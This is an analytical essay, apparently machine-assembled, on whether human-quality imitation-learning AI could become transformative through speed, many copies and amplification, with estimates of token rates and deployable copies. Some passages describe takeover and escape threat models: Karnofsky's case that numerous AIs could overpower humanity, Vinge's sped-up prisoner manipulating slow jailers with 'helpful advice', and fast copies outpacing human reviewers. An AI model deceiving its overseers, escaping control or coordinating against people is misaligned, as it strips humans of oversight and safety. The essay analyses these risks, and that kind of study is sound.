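# Speed, Copies and Amplification: What AI of Human Quality Could Do

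## The human-quality ceiling and three ways to do more beneath it

Imitation learning trains AI systems on records of what people did in particular situations, such as the move a player chose in a chess position or the word a writer put next in an unfinished sentence. A system trained this way, called an imitation learner, is trained to produce the actions or words a person would have produced in a new situation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, begin as imitation learners of human text.

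*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) describes the usual case, a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers. The network receives a context from the record and assigns a probability to each possible action. Training adjusts the numbers slightly so that the action the person took becomes a little more probable, and repeats this across the record. The trained network can then be used on contexts that the record doesn't contain.

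Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average, over all entries in the record, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the action the person took. It is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies in the human data. Suppose that doctors who see a certain set of symptoms write down the right diagnosis 70% of the time and one particular wrong diagnosis the other 30%. A network that gives the two diagnoses those same probabilities has a cross-entropy of about 0.61 on these cases. A network that gives the right diagnosis a probability of 99% would be a better doctor, but its cross-entropy is about 1.39, so further training would push it back towards the doctors' error rate.

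The quality ceiling is the assumption that no single piece of a system's thinking is better than an expert human's. A perfect imitator of an expert does only as well as the expert, on average. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see no reason to believe that pure imitation would generalise beyond the ability of the people imitated. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) makes the same point for designers: an imitation learner should mostly act only as its human mentor would, so anyone who wants to outperform the mentor has to build another kind of agent.

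The human-quality ceiling is an unproven assumption, and it has exceptions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which means taking the model's most probable answer instead of drawing one at random according to the probabilities. With this sampling, a network that had learned the 70/30 split in the doctors example would give the right diagnosis every time.

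In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with simulated experts. They invented facts about fictional people and places, then gave each expert a random share of the true facts and filled the rest of that expert's knowledge with errors. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at low temperature. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, it did about as well as a single expert. For any one fact, about twenty experts know the truth, while the errors of the other eighty are spread over many different wrong answers, so the truth is the most common single answer. This fails where people share a misconception, which Abreu and colleagues acknowledge they often do. Even then, a model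 can beat every individual if people write mostly about what they know, since lawyers, for example, would write most of the text on law.

Most of this is consistent with the ceiling, if the ceiling means the best human on each question rather than one person on all of them. Every answer the model gave in the experiment was one that some expert had already given. The same paper describes another mechanism that does exceed the ceiling. One expert may know who founded a company, and another may know where that founder was born. A model that has learned both facts can name the birthplace of the company's founder, which neither expert could do alone. The gain is modest, and a researcher with access to both experts would have reached the same answer, so the ceiling is a fair approximation for the argument that follows.

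### The argument from the ceiling

A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, was surprised at how capable it had become while still behaving in a friendly and correctable way, and wondered how far this should change his estimate of the danger from AI. He put the matter to the safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. Byrnes thinks such behaviour is weak evidence about the systems that worry him, and his essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) gives the reasoning at length. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.) Reduced to its skeleton, and put in terms of the ceiling, the argument runs:

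1. Today's assistants behave well because they imitate people, and people are mostly not ruthless.
2. Imitation stops at human quality.
3. Transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, has to do work that needs more than human quality.
4. So the good behaviour of today's assistants says little about the systems that matter.

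Byrnes reaches the conclusion by asking how any AI could accomplish something impressive, since random actions never would. He allows two explanations. The AI may copy people who know how to do the thing, or it may search for actions that bring about a chosen outcome, which he calls consequentialism. Copying brings human decency along with human skill, but search brings neither, and by default it will use any means that work. If language models stay imitators, Byrnes expects some other design to reach superintelligence through search. If somebody pushes language models that far, he expects them to get there through search too, so in both cases the decency that came from copying is lost.

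Current models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well whether or not a person would have produced them. The imitator capped at human quality is therefore an idealisation, and evidence from current models bears on it only indirectly. Byrnes holds that these models' abilities still come almost entirely from the imitation phase of training, but a reader of his essay objected that the share of reinforcement learning keeps growing.

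The weak point is step 3. The ceiling limits each piece of thinking, but step 3 is about what a whole system can get done, and there are at least three ways to get more done without raising the ceiling. An operator can run the imitator faster than a person thinks, or run many copies of it, where a copy is one running instance of a trained model. An engineer can also combine many calls to the limited system so that the whole answers questions that one call cannot, a technique known as amplification. In the same way, a clerk who can multiply only single digits can use paper and a procedure to multiply numbers of any length.

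Byrnes's best example of going far beyond existing knowledge supports the attack on step 3. He points out that people have the same brain design they had in Pleistocene Africa, and that they invented language, science, industry and a $100 trillion economy without anyone giving them training data. But every thought in that history was, by definition, of human quality. Turning those thoughts into an industrial civilisation took a great many people, a great deal of time, and ways of organising and writing down the results. If fast, numerous imitators had all of these, step 3 would be false.

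Byrnes answers this in the discussion below the essay. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world, running for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether anyone would open the box to find new sciences. He believes this is impossible for current language models. Ideas have to accumulate, and something has to select which ones are worth keeping. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, he expects errors to compound until the effort fails. He says a selection process that worked for centuries would have to rest on consequentialism, and its influence would slowly dilute whatever the models had acquired from people.

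A commenter replied that people in such a box would invent things, so a model that could not was a bad imitation of people. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe today and Joe after a month of studying category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), but it cannot imitate the change from one to the other in a way that would carry over to a subject outside its training data. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand students, he said, will pick up category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to learn. The commenter wondered how much this matters, since competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent a good deal by taking obsessive notes.

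Byrnes now claims that imitation misses one particular human ability, open-ended learning, and that without it even many fast copies would soon run out of new things to do. He is no longer defending the claim that important work needs thoughts better than an expert's. His new claim is narrower and more plausible than step 3 as written, but it rests on his judgement of how language models work, because nobody has run the box experiment. Even if he is right, much valuable work needs no new science, and fast copies of a competent engineer could do it with what the engineer already knows.

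### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The idea that a system might surpass people without having better thoughts is older than language models. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, condenses his definitions in its entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*:

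- A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects, and its overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any cognitive system in existence now.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

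*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, explains quality by the gap between people and other animals, which in practice cannot do some human tasks at all. The guide also compares the forms to three ways a baker can improve: baking a cake sooner, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

The quality ceiling rules out quality superintelligence in any single copy but leaves the other two forms open. Running an imitator faster leads towards speed superintelligence. Copying and amplification both lead towards collective superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* says its builders can improve by adding more intellects, as copying does, or by organising them better, as amplification does. However, if a well-organised group of limited workers reliably answers questions that none of its members could even follow, it may look much like quality superintelligence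 from outside. Bostrom's scheme does not settle whether amplification can ever organise a group that well.

Each form suits different tasks. Collective systems do best on tasks that split into parts workers can finish in parallel, though communication between the parts adds overhead. In the reading-group guide's example, someone running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search.

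Bostrom uses "direct reach" for the tasks that each form is especially good at. He adds that the forms have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually bring about the others. Suppose the capped imitator cannot do transformative work itself, but many fast copies of it could design the system that does. Then step 3 of the argument from the ceiling might be true of the last system in the chain, but the imitators would still be among the systems that matter, because they would have built it. It would be worth knowing how they behaved while building it, and the behaviour of today's assistants would be some evidence about that.

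### Two conclusions from one observation

Writers who accept that speed and numbers can make up for a ceiling on quality have drawn opposite conclusions. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with merely human abilities could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. In the 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen asked whether a large number of fast human imitations could keep anyone from building dangerous AI, and listed their speed and number as reasons for optimism.

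Karnofsky and Cohen largely agree about how much a population of capped systems could do. Their arguments are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the systems would try to do. Karnofsky assumes the systems would coordinate against people and postpones the question of why. Cohen assumes they would faithfully imitate contented people who earnestly try to follow instructions.

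Cohen and Hutter have since given an argument for the hopeful assumption. They write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction, so an imitator that took control and let extinction happen would be a conspicuously poor imitation. The claim about extinction carries over to large populations better than the claim about control. Everyone in the historical record had one body and thought at ordinary speed, so the fact that none of them took over the world is little evidence of what the same person would or could do as a million copies running a hundred times faster.

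Whether the ceiling matters therefore depends on three questions, and people who argue about it often answer one while believing they have answered another.

Whether capped systems could transform the world depends on how much progress is limited by the amount of thinking, rather than by the quality of thinking, experiments or factories. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, wrote that human brain power is arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If he was right, much more thinking of human quality would speed up that development considerably.

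Imitators able to transform the economy would not necessarily be able to overpower people. They might remake the economy while staying under human direction, or while rival populations of imitators held one another in check. To overpower people, they would need a shared aim, a way to coordinate on it, and control over machines and money whose owners would try to take them back.

Does the ceiling still help those who oversee these systems? It could, even if the answer to both other questions were yes. Many accounts of how AI might escape control rely on plans that no human could understand, however long they studied them. A capped system has no such plans, at least within any one piece of its thinking, so a competent reviewer with enough time could follow each step. But a thousand copies running at a hundred times human speed do a hundred thousand years of human thinking in a year, and no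 staff of reviewers could read more than a small fraction of it.

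## Running one mind faster

A system's speed-up factor is how many times faster it does the same mental work than a person. At a factor of 100, an imitator does 100 hours of human thinking in one hour, and those 100 hours are its subjective time. According to Bostrom's 2014 book, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

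He is roughly right. Eight hours at 10,000 times human speed is 80,000 hours of thinking, which is nine years without a break, or forty years at 2,000 working hours a year. At a million times human speed, eight hours is 8 million hours of thinking, which is 913 years without a break, or 4,000 working years.

A sped-up mind would spend much of its time waiting. If a colleague takes thirty seconds to answer a question, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed waits three and a half subjective days, and one running at a million times human speed waits nearly a year. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom's suggestion that such a mind might cope by living in a virtual world or by being very small.

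Bostrom takes such speeds seriously because electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons, and signals can pass between them about two million times faster. But a system, such as a language model, can be much slower than its parts.

### How fast language models write

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about three quarters of an English word. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) reports the speeds of commercial services in 2024. The fastest, excluding one company with its own specialised chips, ran Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion adjustable numbers, at about 150 tokens per second. These timings apply fairly directly to the capped imitator, because a network's speed depends on its size, design and chips, and hardly at all on whether its training included reinforcement learning.

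People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute and read it silently at roughly 240, or about 3.3 and 5.3 tokens per second. Thinking has no agreed rate, since much of it happens without words. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, equates 230 tokens per second with about 20 times human thinking speed. That implies a human rate of about 11.5 tokens per second, which is assumed for convenience rather than measured.

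| Writing speed | Times human speech | Times silent reading | Times human thinking, at Dean's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens per second (Llama 3 70B in 2024) | 45 | 28 | 13 |
| 230 tokens per second (Dean's forecast for early 2027) | 69 | 43 | 20 |
| 1,350 tokens per second (Dean's calculation for 2027 chips arranged for speed) | 405 | 253 | 117 |

The last row is optimistic because Dean assumes that the connections between chips cause no delay. Erdil finds that this delay is the main limit on how fast models run.

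Tokens per second can also mislead, because a model may need many tokens for a thought that a person has quickly. The speed-up therefore varies by task. Suppose a model writes 150 tokens per second. If it needs 9,000 tokens of working to solve a problem that an expert solves in one minute, it also takes a minute, and the speed-up factor is 1. If it needs 45,000 tokens of notes and drafting to produce a report that takes the expert two working days, it finishes in five minutes, and the factor is about 190.

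### Why text comes out one token at a time

Once the network has given each possible next token a probability, the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole network again. It can't start on the tenth token before it has the ninth, because the ninth may change what the tenth should be. Because this work is serial, extra machines can't each write part of the sentence. When the model reads a document, though, all the tokens already exist, so the chips can process them in parallel.

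Each run of the network takes time for two main reasons. The chips have to read the weights, as engineers call the network's adjustable numbers, out of memory. If the weights are spread over several chips, the chips also have to exchange partial results several times in each of the network's layers, which have to run in order. In Erdil's simplified model, the two delays add up:

time per token = (layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange) + (size of the weights ÷ (number of chips × memory speed))

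Adding chips shortens the time spent reading weights, since each chip has fewer to read, but it lengthens the time spent on exchanges, because results have to travel between more chips. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four exchanges in each, and its weights take up 140 gigabytes. An H100, the standard Nvidia chip of 2023 and 2024, reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so a single chip would need 42 milliseconds per token to read the weights if it could hold the whole model. Erdil's optimum is 26 chips, which cut the reading to 1.6 milliseconds and add 2.6 milliseconds of exchanges, for a speed of 234 tokens per second. With 100 chips the reading takes only 0.4 milliseconds, but the exchanges take 5.8, and the speed falls to about 160 tokens per second.

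The number of requests a server handles together, called the batch size, also affects speed. One reading of the weights serves every request in the batch. On an H100, about 300 requests can share a reading before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and past that point every request slows down. Larger batches also give the chips more data to exchange. An operator who wants the highest speed therefore runs small batches, which cost more per token and allow fewer copies.

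Speculative decoding partly avoids the serial bottleneck. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and because the draft already exists, the large model can check all of them in a single run. If the small model gave a drafted token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the software keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from a corrected version of the large model's probabilities. The resulting text has exactly the same statistics as text written by the large model alone. If the large model accepts each token with probability 80% and the draft is five tokens long, each run yields 3.4 tokens on average. Drafting also takes time, so Erdil estimates an overall speedup of up to about a factor of two.

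Erdil's fuller model adds a fixed start-up delay to every exchange. Even with speculative decoding and compressed weights, it gives Llama 3 70B a maximum of 189 tokens per second on H100s. The maximum for GPT-4, whose design Erdil takes from an outside report, is 106. As a rule of thumb, speed falls with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large writes half as fast. This makes it hard for the most faithful imitator to also be the fastest.

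Better chips speed up a model less than their specifications suggest. The company Groq sells a chip with about 24 times the memory speed of Nvidia's H100, but in 2024 its service was only two to three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia hardware. At a fixed cost per token, each new generation of Nvidia chips up to the H100 increased speed by about 25%.

None of this comes near Bostrom's figures. To think 10,000 times faster than a person at Dean's rate, a model would have to produce a token every 8.7 microseconds. When Llama 3 70B runs on several chips, they exchange data 320 times per token, one exchange after another, which would take 320 microseconds even at one microsecond each. Bostrom had in mind a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical software copy of a particular person's brain, on hardware that nobody has built. For something like today's language models, it is more reasonable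 to expect a speedup of between ten and a few hundred times, and the next generation or two of chips will probably not change that much.

### What speed leaves untouched

Even a factor of 100 applies only to the thinking. The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s how much a job gains when only part of it speeds up. If thinking takes up a share f of a project's original length, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by the factor

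S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 1,000 days, with 900 days of thinking and 100 days of laboratory work. At 100 times human speed, the thinking takes 9 days and the laboratory work still takes 100, so the project finishes in 109 days, about 9 times sooner. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking takes about two hours, but the project still needs about 100 days, so the extra hundredfold increase in speed saves only about nine days. If only half of the original project were thinking, faster thinking could at most halve its length.

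Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had made the same objection without the algebra. On his blog, The Technium, he uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. He quotes an essay that claims people could probably solve the hardest problems if they had hundreds of years to think about them, which is very close to the case for speed. Kelly answers that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age, and that nobody could read about every past nuclear experiment and come up with a working fusion reactor in a day. Someone has to run experiments, build prototypes and watch them fail. A mouse lives for two or three years, so three successive studies of mouse lifespan take six to nine years, whoever designs them.

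Kelly is right that discoveries would not be instant. His argument is less convincing against large but finite gains, and he himself hopes that AI will speed up discovery considerably. A ninefold speedup would bring patients a drug in two years instead of eighteen. The share of work that is thinking varies a great deal between fields. Thinking is nearly all of the work in pure mathematics and much of software. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers, which are fast but in short supply.

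Amdahl's formula also treats the amount of laboratory work as fixed, but a fast thinker could reduce it. Between one result and the next, a team at 100 times human speed has months or years of subjective time to reanalyze old data and work out which of ten possible experiments would settle the question. Sometimes the data already exist and only the theory is missing. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed, but general relativity explained the extra drift only in 1915.

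In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf doubts a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will compress the discoveries of the 21st century into five to ten years. That means research at ten to twenty times its present pace. For thinking at 100 times human speed to produce this speedup alone, thinking would have to account for 91% to 96% of the time that research takes now. That share seems much too high for biology, where Amodei's hopes are highest. Reaching that pace would also require, for example, many laboratories working in parallel or far fewer wasted experiments.

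### Whether time can replace quality

Mercury's orbit is a harder problem for the fast imitator. Explaining it took an idea from Einstein that an ordinary physicist might not have found even with a few extra centuries. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, raised this doubt in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He calls a mind that is only faster than a human one "weakly superhuman" and distinguishes it from a strongly superhuman mind, which thinks in ways that people can't. He then imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight.

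A thousand years of thinking would clearly not give a dog human insight, but the dog is a poor model for the expert. Experts can write down what they learned yesterday and build on what others worked out last year. A dog can do neither, so its thousand years would repeat the same few years. Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers, dates from 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. No mathematician of 1637 could have proved it in one lifetime. Yet people thought of every step towards the proof, and Wiles could follow all the steps he needed. So a few centuries of expert thought can solve some problems that no expert could solve in one lifetime. The dog shows that for other problems no amount of expert thought may be enough, and nobody knows how many of the important ones are of that kind.

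Thousands of people with different training and interests produced those centuries of mathematics. One mind thinking for 350 years might spend 300 of them stuck on one unproductive approach. *Superintelligence 5* leans toward the view that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, since it could try different approaches at different times. A faithful imitation of one person would probably be bad at this, because people find it hard to drop their own habits of thought. Its operator could avoid this problem by running imitations of different experts in turn on the same machine.

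Stamina may be a tighter limit. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At the millionfold speedup he was discussing, three weeks is more than 57,000 subjective years. At a hundredfold speedup, it is less than six years, and people often work on a problem for longer than that. But no human has thought for longer than a lifetime, so an AI that imitates people would have no examples to follow beyond that point.

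Vinge thinks even weakly superhuman minds could be dangerous. He imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Vinge argues that, over some years of his own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. During those years, the jailers would have had only a few minutes to think.

### Speed without learning

Subjective time is worth having only if the system gets as much out of each hour as a person would. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of Waymo's self-driving software, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, equivalent to hundreds of human lifetimes at the wheel, and can still drive in circles for no apparent reason. Driving is very different from mathematics, but Waymo's software at least learns from its experience, which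 a language model in normal use does not.

The missing ability is continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A leading model's weights stay frozen after its release. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking up notes in a separate database. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a chatbot to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

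Whatever a frozen model has worked out since its training has to fit into its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Running the model faster fills the context sooner but does not enlarge it. At Dean's rate of 11.5 tokens per second, a context of a million tokens holds about 24 hours of human thinking. After one subjective day, the model has to carry on from summaries and stored notes, and anything they leave out is lost. The subjective centuries would then be a very long series of single days, each starting with no memory of the earlier ones beyond those summaries and notes.

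Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitation misses continual learning. In an exchange with another researcher, he illustrated this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In his example, AlphaZero's training stops when its chess rating reaches 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. A second network is trained to imitate the complete record of AlphaZero's climb from beginner to 2500. That network is then frozen and has to continue the climb to 3500, far above any human player.

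Byrnes is sure this would fail. AlphaZero improves because its code makes it play millions of games, consulting its network thousands of times for each move and adjusting the network's weights based on the results. The frozen imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all those adjustments without making any. Byrnes thinks a person who gains real expertise in a new subject over months undergoes the same kind of change.

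The other researcher disagreed, and a third participant described how a language model might do it for Go. The model writes out a position with an estimate of how good each move is, looks a few moves ahead, and writes down better estimates. Training on these estimates improves the model, and the cycle repeats. Byrnes did not object, because the training step changes the weights and his claim is only about systems whose weights stay fixed.

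Byrnes has a second thought experiment for people who think a frozen model could get by with good notes. In it, a language model is trained on text with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and is then given several textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. A model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build up these ideas, and it has to start again for every token. Its own notes don't help, in his view, because the next run of the network can't follow them any better than it could follow the textbooks. A human student who rereads the same page after a month understands it, because her brain has changed.

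A commenter on the essay disputes the part about notes. The commenter argues that when a model writes a sentence, conclusions from its last layers become input for its first ones, so it can reason through more steps than its layers allow in a single run. A model might learn through reinforcement learning to write explanations that suit its own way of reading, though the commenter concedes that current models are bad at this. Byrnes replies that no explanation, however well written, could teach eigenvectors to a model that has never encountered matrices in a single run of the network.

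Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models do worst on private codebases unlike anything in their training data. Both facts fit his theory, but they fit equally well with the milder view that models learn something from their context, though badly. The milder view seems more likely to me than the view that such learning is impossible, but even then much of the subjective time would be wasted.

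How much would be wasted depends on the job. Routine engineering would lose little, since each repair takes well under a subjective day. The same commenter thinks that even in AI research, plenty of the remaining improvements need hardly any new concepts. A frozen imitator would fall furthest behind the person it imitates on long projects that build one new idea on another, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did.

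The weights may not stay frozen for long. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for updating them during use are closer than most people assume. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay cites February 2026 work by the company Sakana AI, which trained a network to turn a document almost instantly into a small set of changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. If a method for updating weights during use does work, a fast imitator could use its subjective centuries, but part of what it knew and wanted would come from that method rather than from the person it was trained to imitate. Byrnes therefore thinks that arguments for the safety of pure imitation would no longer apply to it.

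## How many copies could run

If one fast imitator can't do enough thinking, its owner can run more copies. A trained model is a file of weights, so another copy needs no further training, but it does need chip time and memory. To estimate how many copies could run, researchers divide the available hardware by what one copy uses. Their estimates range from about a hundred thousand to billions because they count different hardware and disagree about how much one copy needs.

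### Why training costs so much more than running

To write one token, a network performs about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses. Training on one token takes about three times as many, because the computer also has to calculate how to adjust each weight. Training takes so much computation mainly because of the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person 90,000 years to read without a break.

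That training therefore took as many operations as writing 45 trillion tokens. A human thinking at Dean's rate of 11.5 tokens per second would take about 124,000 years to produce that many. If the training took 100 days, the same chips could then run about 450,000 copies at human speed for another 100 days.

In practice the chips would run fewer copies, because chips that write one token at a time spend much of that time waiting for memory. Dean assumes that chips achieve 30% to 40% of their rated arithmetic speed in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing and other trends in AI, assumes 5% to 30% when chips serve users. Across these ranges, the reduction in copies is anything from none to a factor of eight.

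### Karnofsky's 300 million years

Karnofsky made this calculation in 2022 for a system that did not exist. In the footnotes of his post on Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer, and supposes that it arrives around 2036. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The training budget would then pay for this much running time:

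10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

10^16 seconds ÷ 3.2 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 310 million years

He rounds this to 300 million years, or several hundred million copies running for about a year each. That many copies would be more than a thousand times Google's staff and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The 300 million years is a total amount of work, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. If the chips took a year to train the model, they can run about 300 million copies at a time. If the training took 100 days, there must be more chips, and they can run over a billion copies.

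Both inputs were guesses that Karnofsky took from Bio Anchors, a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing transformative AI will need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that running the AI takes about a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes about ten times the computing that the report's central estimate expects to be available in 2036. He chose values that fit an early arrival of such AI, and notes that the central estimates would give even more copies at a later date.

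The result is very sensitive to these choices. If a copy needed 10^15 operations per second, the budget would cover 30 million years instead of 300 million. If instead training took only 10^28 operations, it would cover 3 million. A smaller training run makes human-quality AI cheaper to develop but leaves fewer copies, because a developer who needs fewer chips to train the model has fewer to run it on afterwards. Dean's largest forecast training run ending in early 2027 takes 2 × 10^28 operations, a fiftieth of Karnofsky's figure.

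Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the same method to GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, so the hardware must have performed about 3 × 10^18 operations per second. At 10^12 operations per token, the same hardware could generate 3 million tokens per second. Davidson counted ten tokens per second as one person's work and got 300,000 copies, a thousandth of Karnofsky's number.

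Karnofsky regards his number as a starting point. He thinks the number of copies could quickly reach billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip. A developer would probably also own more chips than the training needed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on computing for research and development.

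### Counting workers by their tokens

In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to count the "digital workers" that OpenAI could already deploy on tasks its models were able to do. Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, produced in a day, and did so in two ways:

- *From the hardware.* OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens.
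- *From usage.* ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens. Other companies' software, which calls the model directly, added perhaps a quarter as much again, for a total of 20 trillion.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. To convert this into workers, Epoch AI used an estimate that people think at about 380 words per minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

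This estimate treats a token from GPT-5 as worth a token of human thought. Epoch AI's other conversion avoids that assumption by using software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR knows how long people take on each task. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so it would need 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour working day. That gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

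Epoch AI combined the two conversions and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how many human tokens equal one of GPT-5's, and the ratio varies by task. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take, but it may need many to find a bug. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with reinforcement learning, which encourages long written reasoning. A model trained only to imitate people might use fewer tokens on the same task, or it might fail at it.

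Epoch AI also tried the method behind many older estimates, which divides the available computing power by that of a brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day are enough for only about 100,000 brains. Each would run around the clock, covering three eight-hour shifts a day, so the number to compare with Epoch AI's other figures is about 350,000 workers.

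The brain method gives so few workers because it assumes that each one needs as much computation as a whole brain. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs about 3 × 10^19 operations in eight hours. GPT-5 needs at most about 1.4 × 10^17, about 200 times fewer, to write the 240,000 tokens that Epoch AI counts as a day's thinking. Part of the difference is real, since a language model doesn't have to move limbs or keep a body upright. But part of it may be that 240,000 of the model's tokens accomplish less than a day of human thinking. For a capped imitator that already exists, the METR conversion is the best of the three methods because it compares finished work, though it covers only software tasks that the model can complete.

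Counts based on tokens also have to separate new text from old. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, receives its whole history again as input at every step. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, found that more than 85% of agents' tokens were text the model had already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Counting those tokens as new work would overestimate the number of workers about sevenfold.

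### Counting agents by their memory

The old text requires little arithmetic because the system saves its intermediate results for every token in the context in a store called the KV cache. Each agent needs its own cache, which takes up memory even while the agent waits for a test to finish. With many agents working on long tasks, the chips can run out of memory before they reach their computing limit.

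Epoch AI's newer estimate starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, published in October 2026, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, the most capable available, or billions if they used efficient open models, whose weights anyone can download.

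These numbers are larger than the 7 million mostly because they cover all the world's chips over a longer period, while the earlier count covered one company's chips for running models in 2025. If an agent works at human speed day and night, it does the work of three people on eight-hour shifts, so 33 million such agents would do the work of about 100 million people.

Tests on real hardware suggest that numbers of this size are plausible. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and chips, has a benchmark that measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once without falling below a set speed, using recordings of agents' work. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per chip for Nvidia's GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. Epoch AI estimates that there were 1.5 million GB300 chips at the end of 2025.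 At the benchmark's rate, those chips alone could run about 86 million agents.

The benchmark's slowest setting requires 20 tokens per second per agent, which is 1.7 times Dean's rate for human thinking. At this setting, a GB300 system supported 91,507 agents per megawatt, according to the news site Forkast. That is 11 watts per agent, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain.

Calculated capacity can be too optimistic. Epoch AI's index of how many agents each type of chip can serve assumes that every agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache. When Epoch AI checked the index against the open model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

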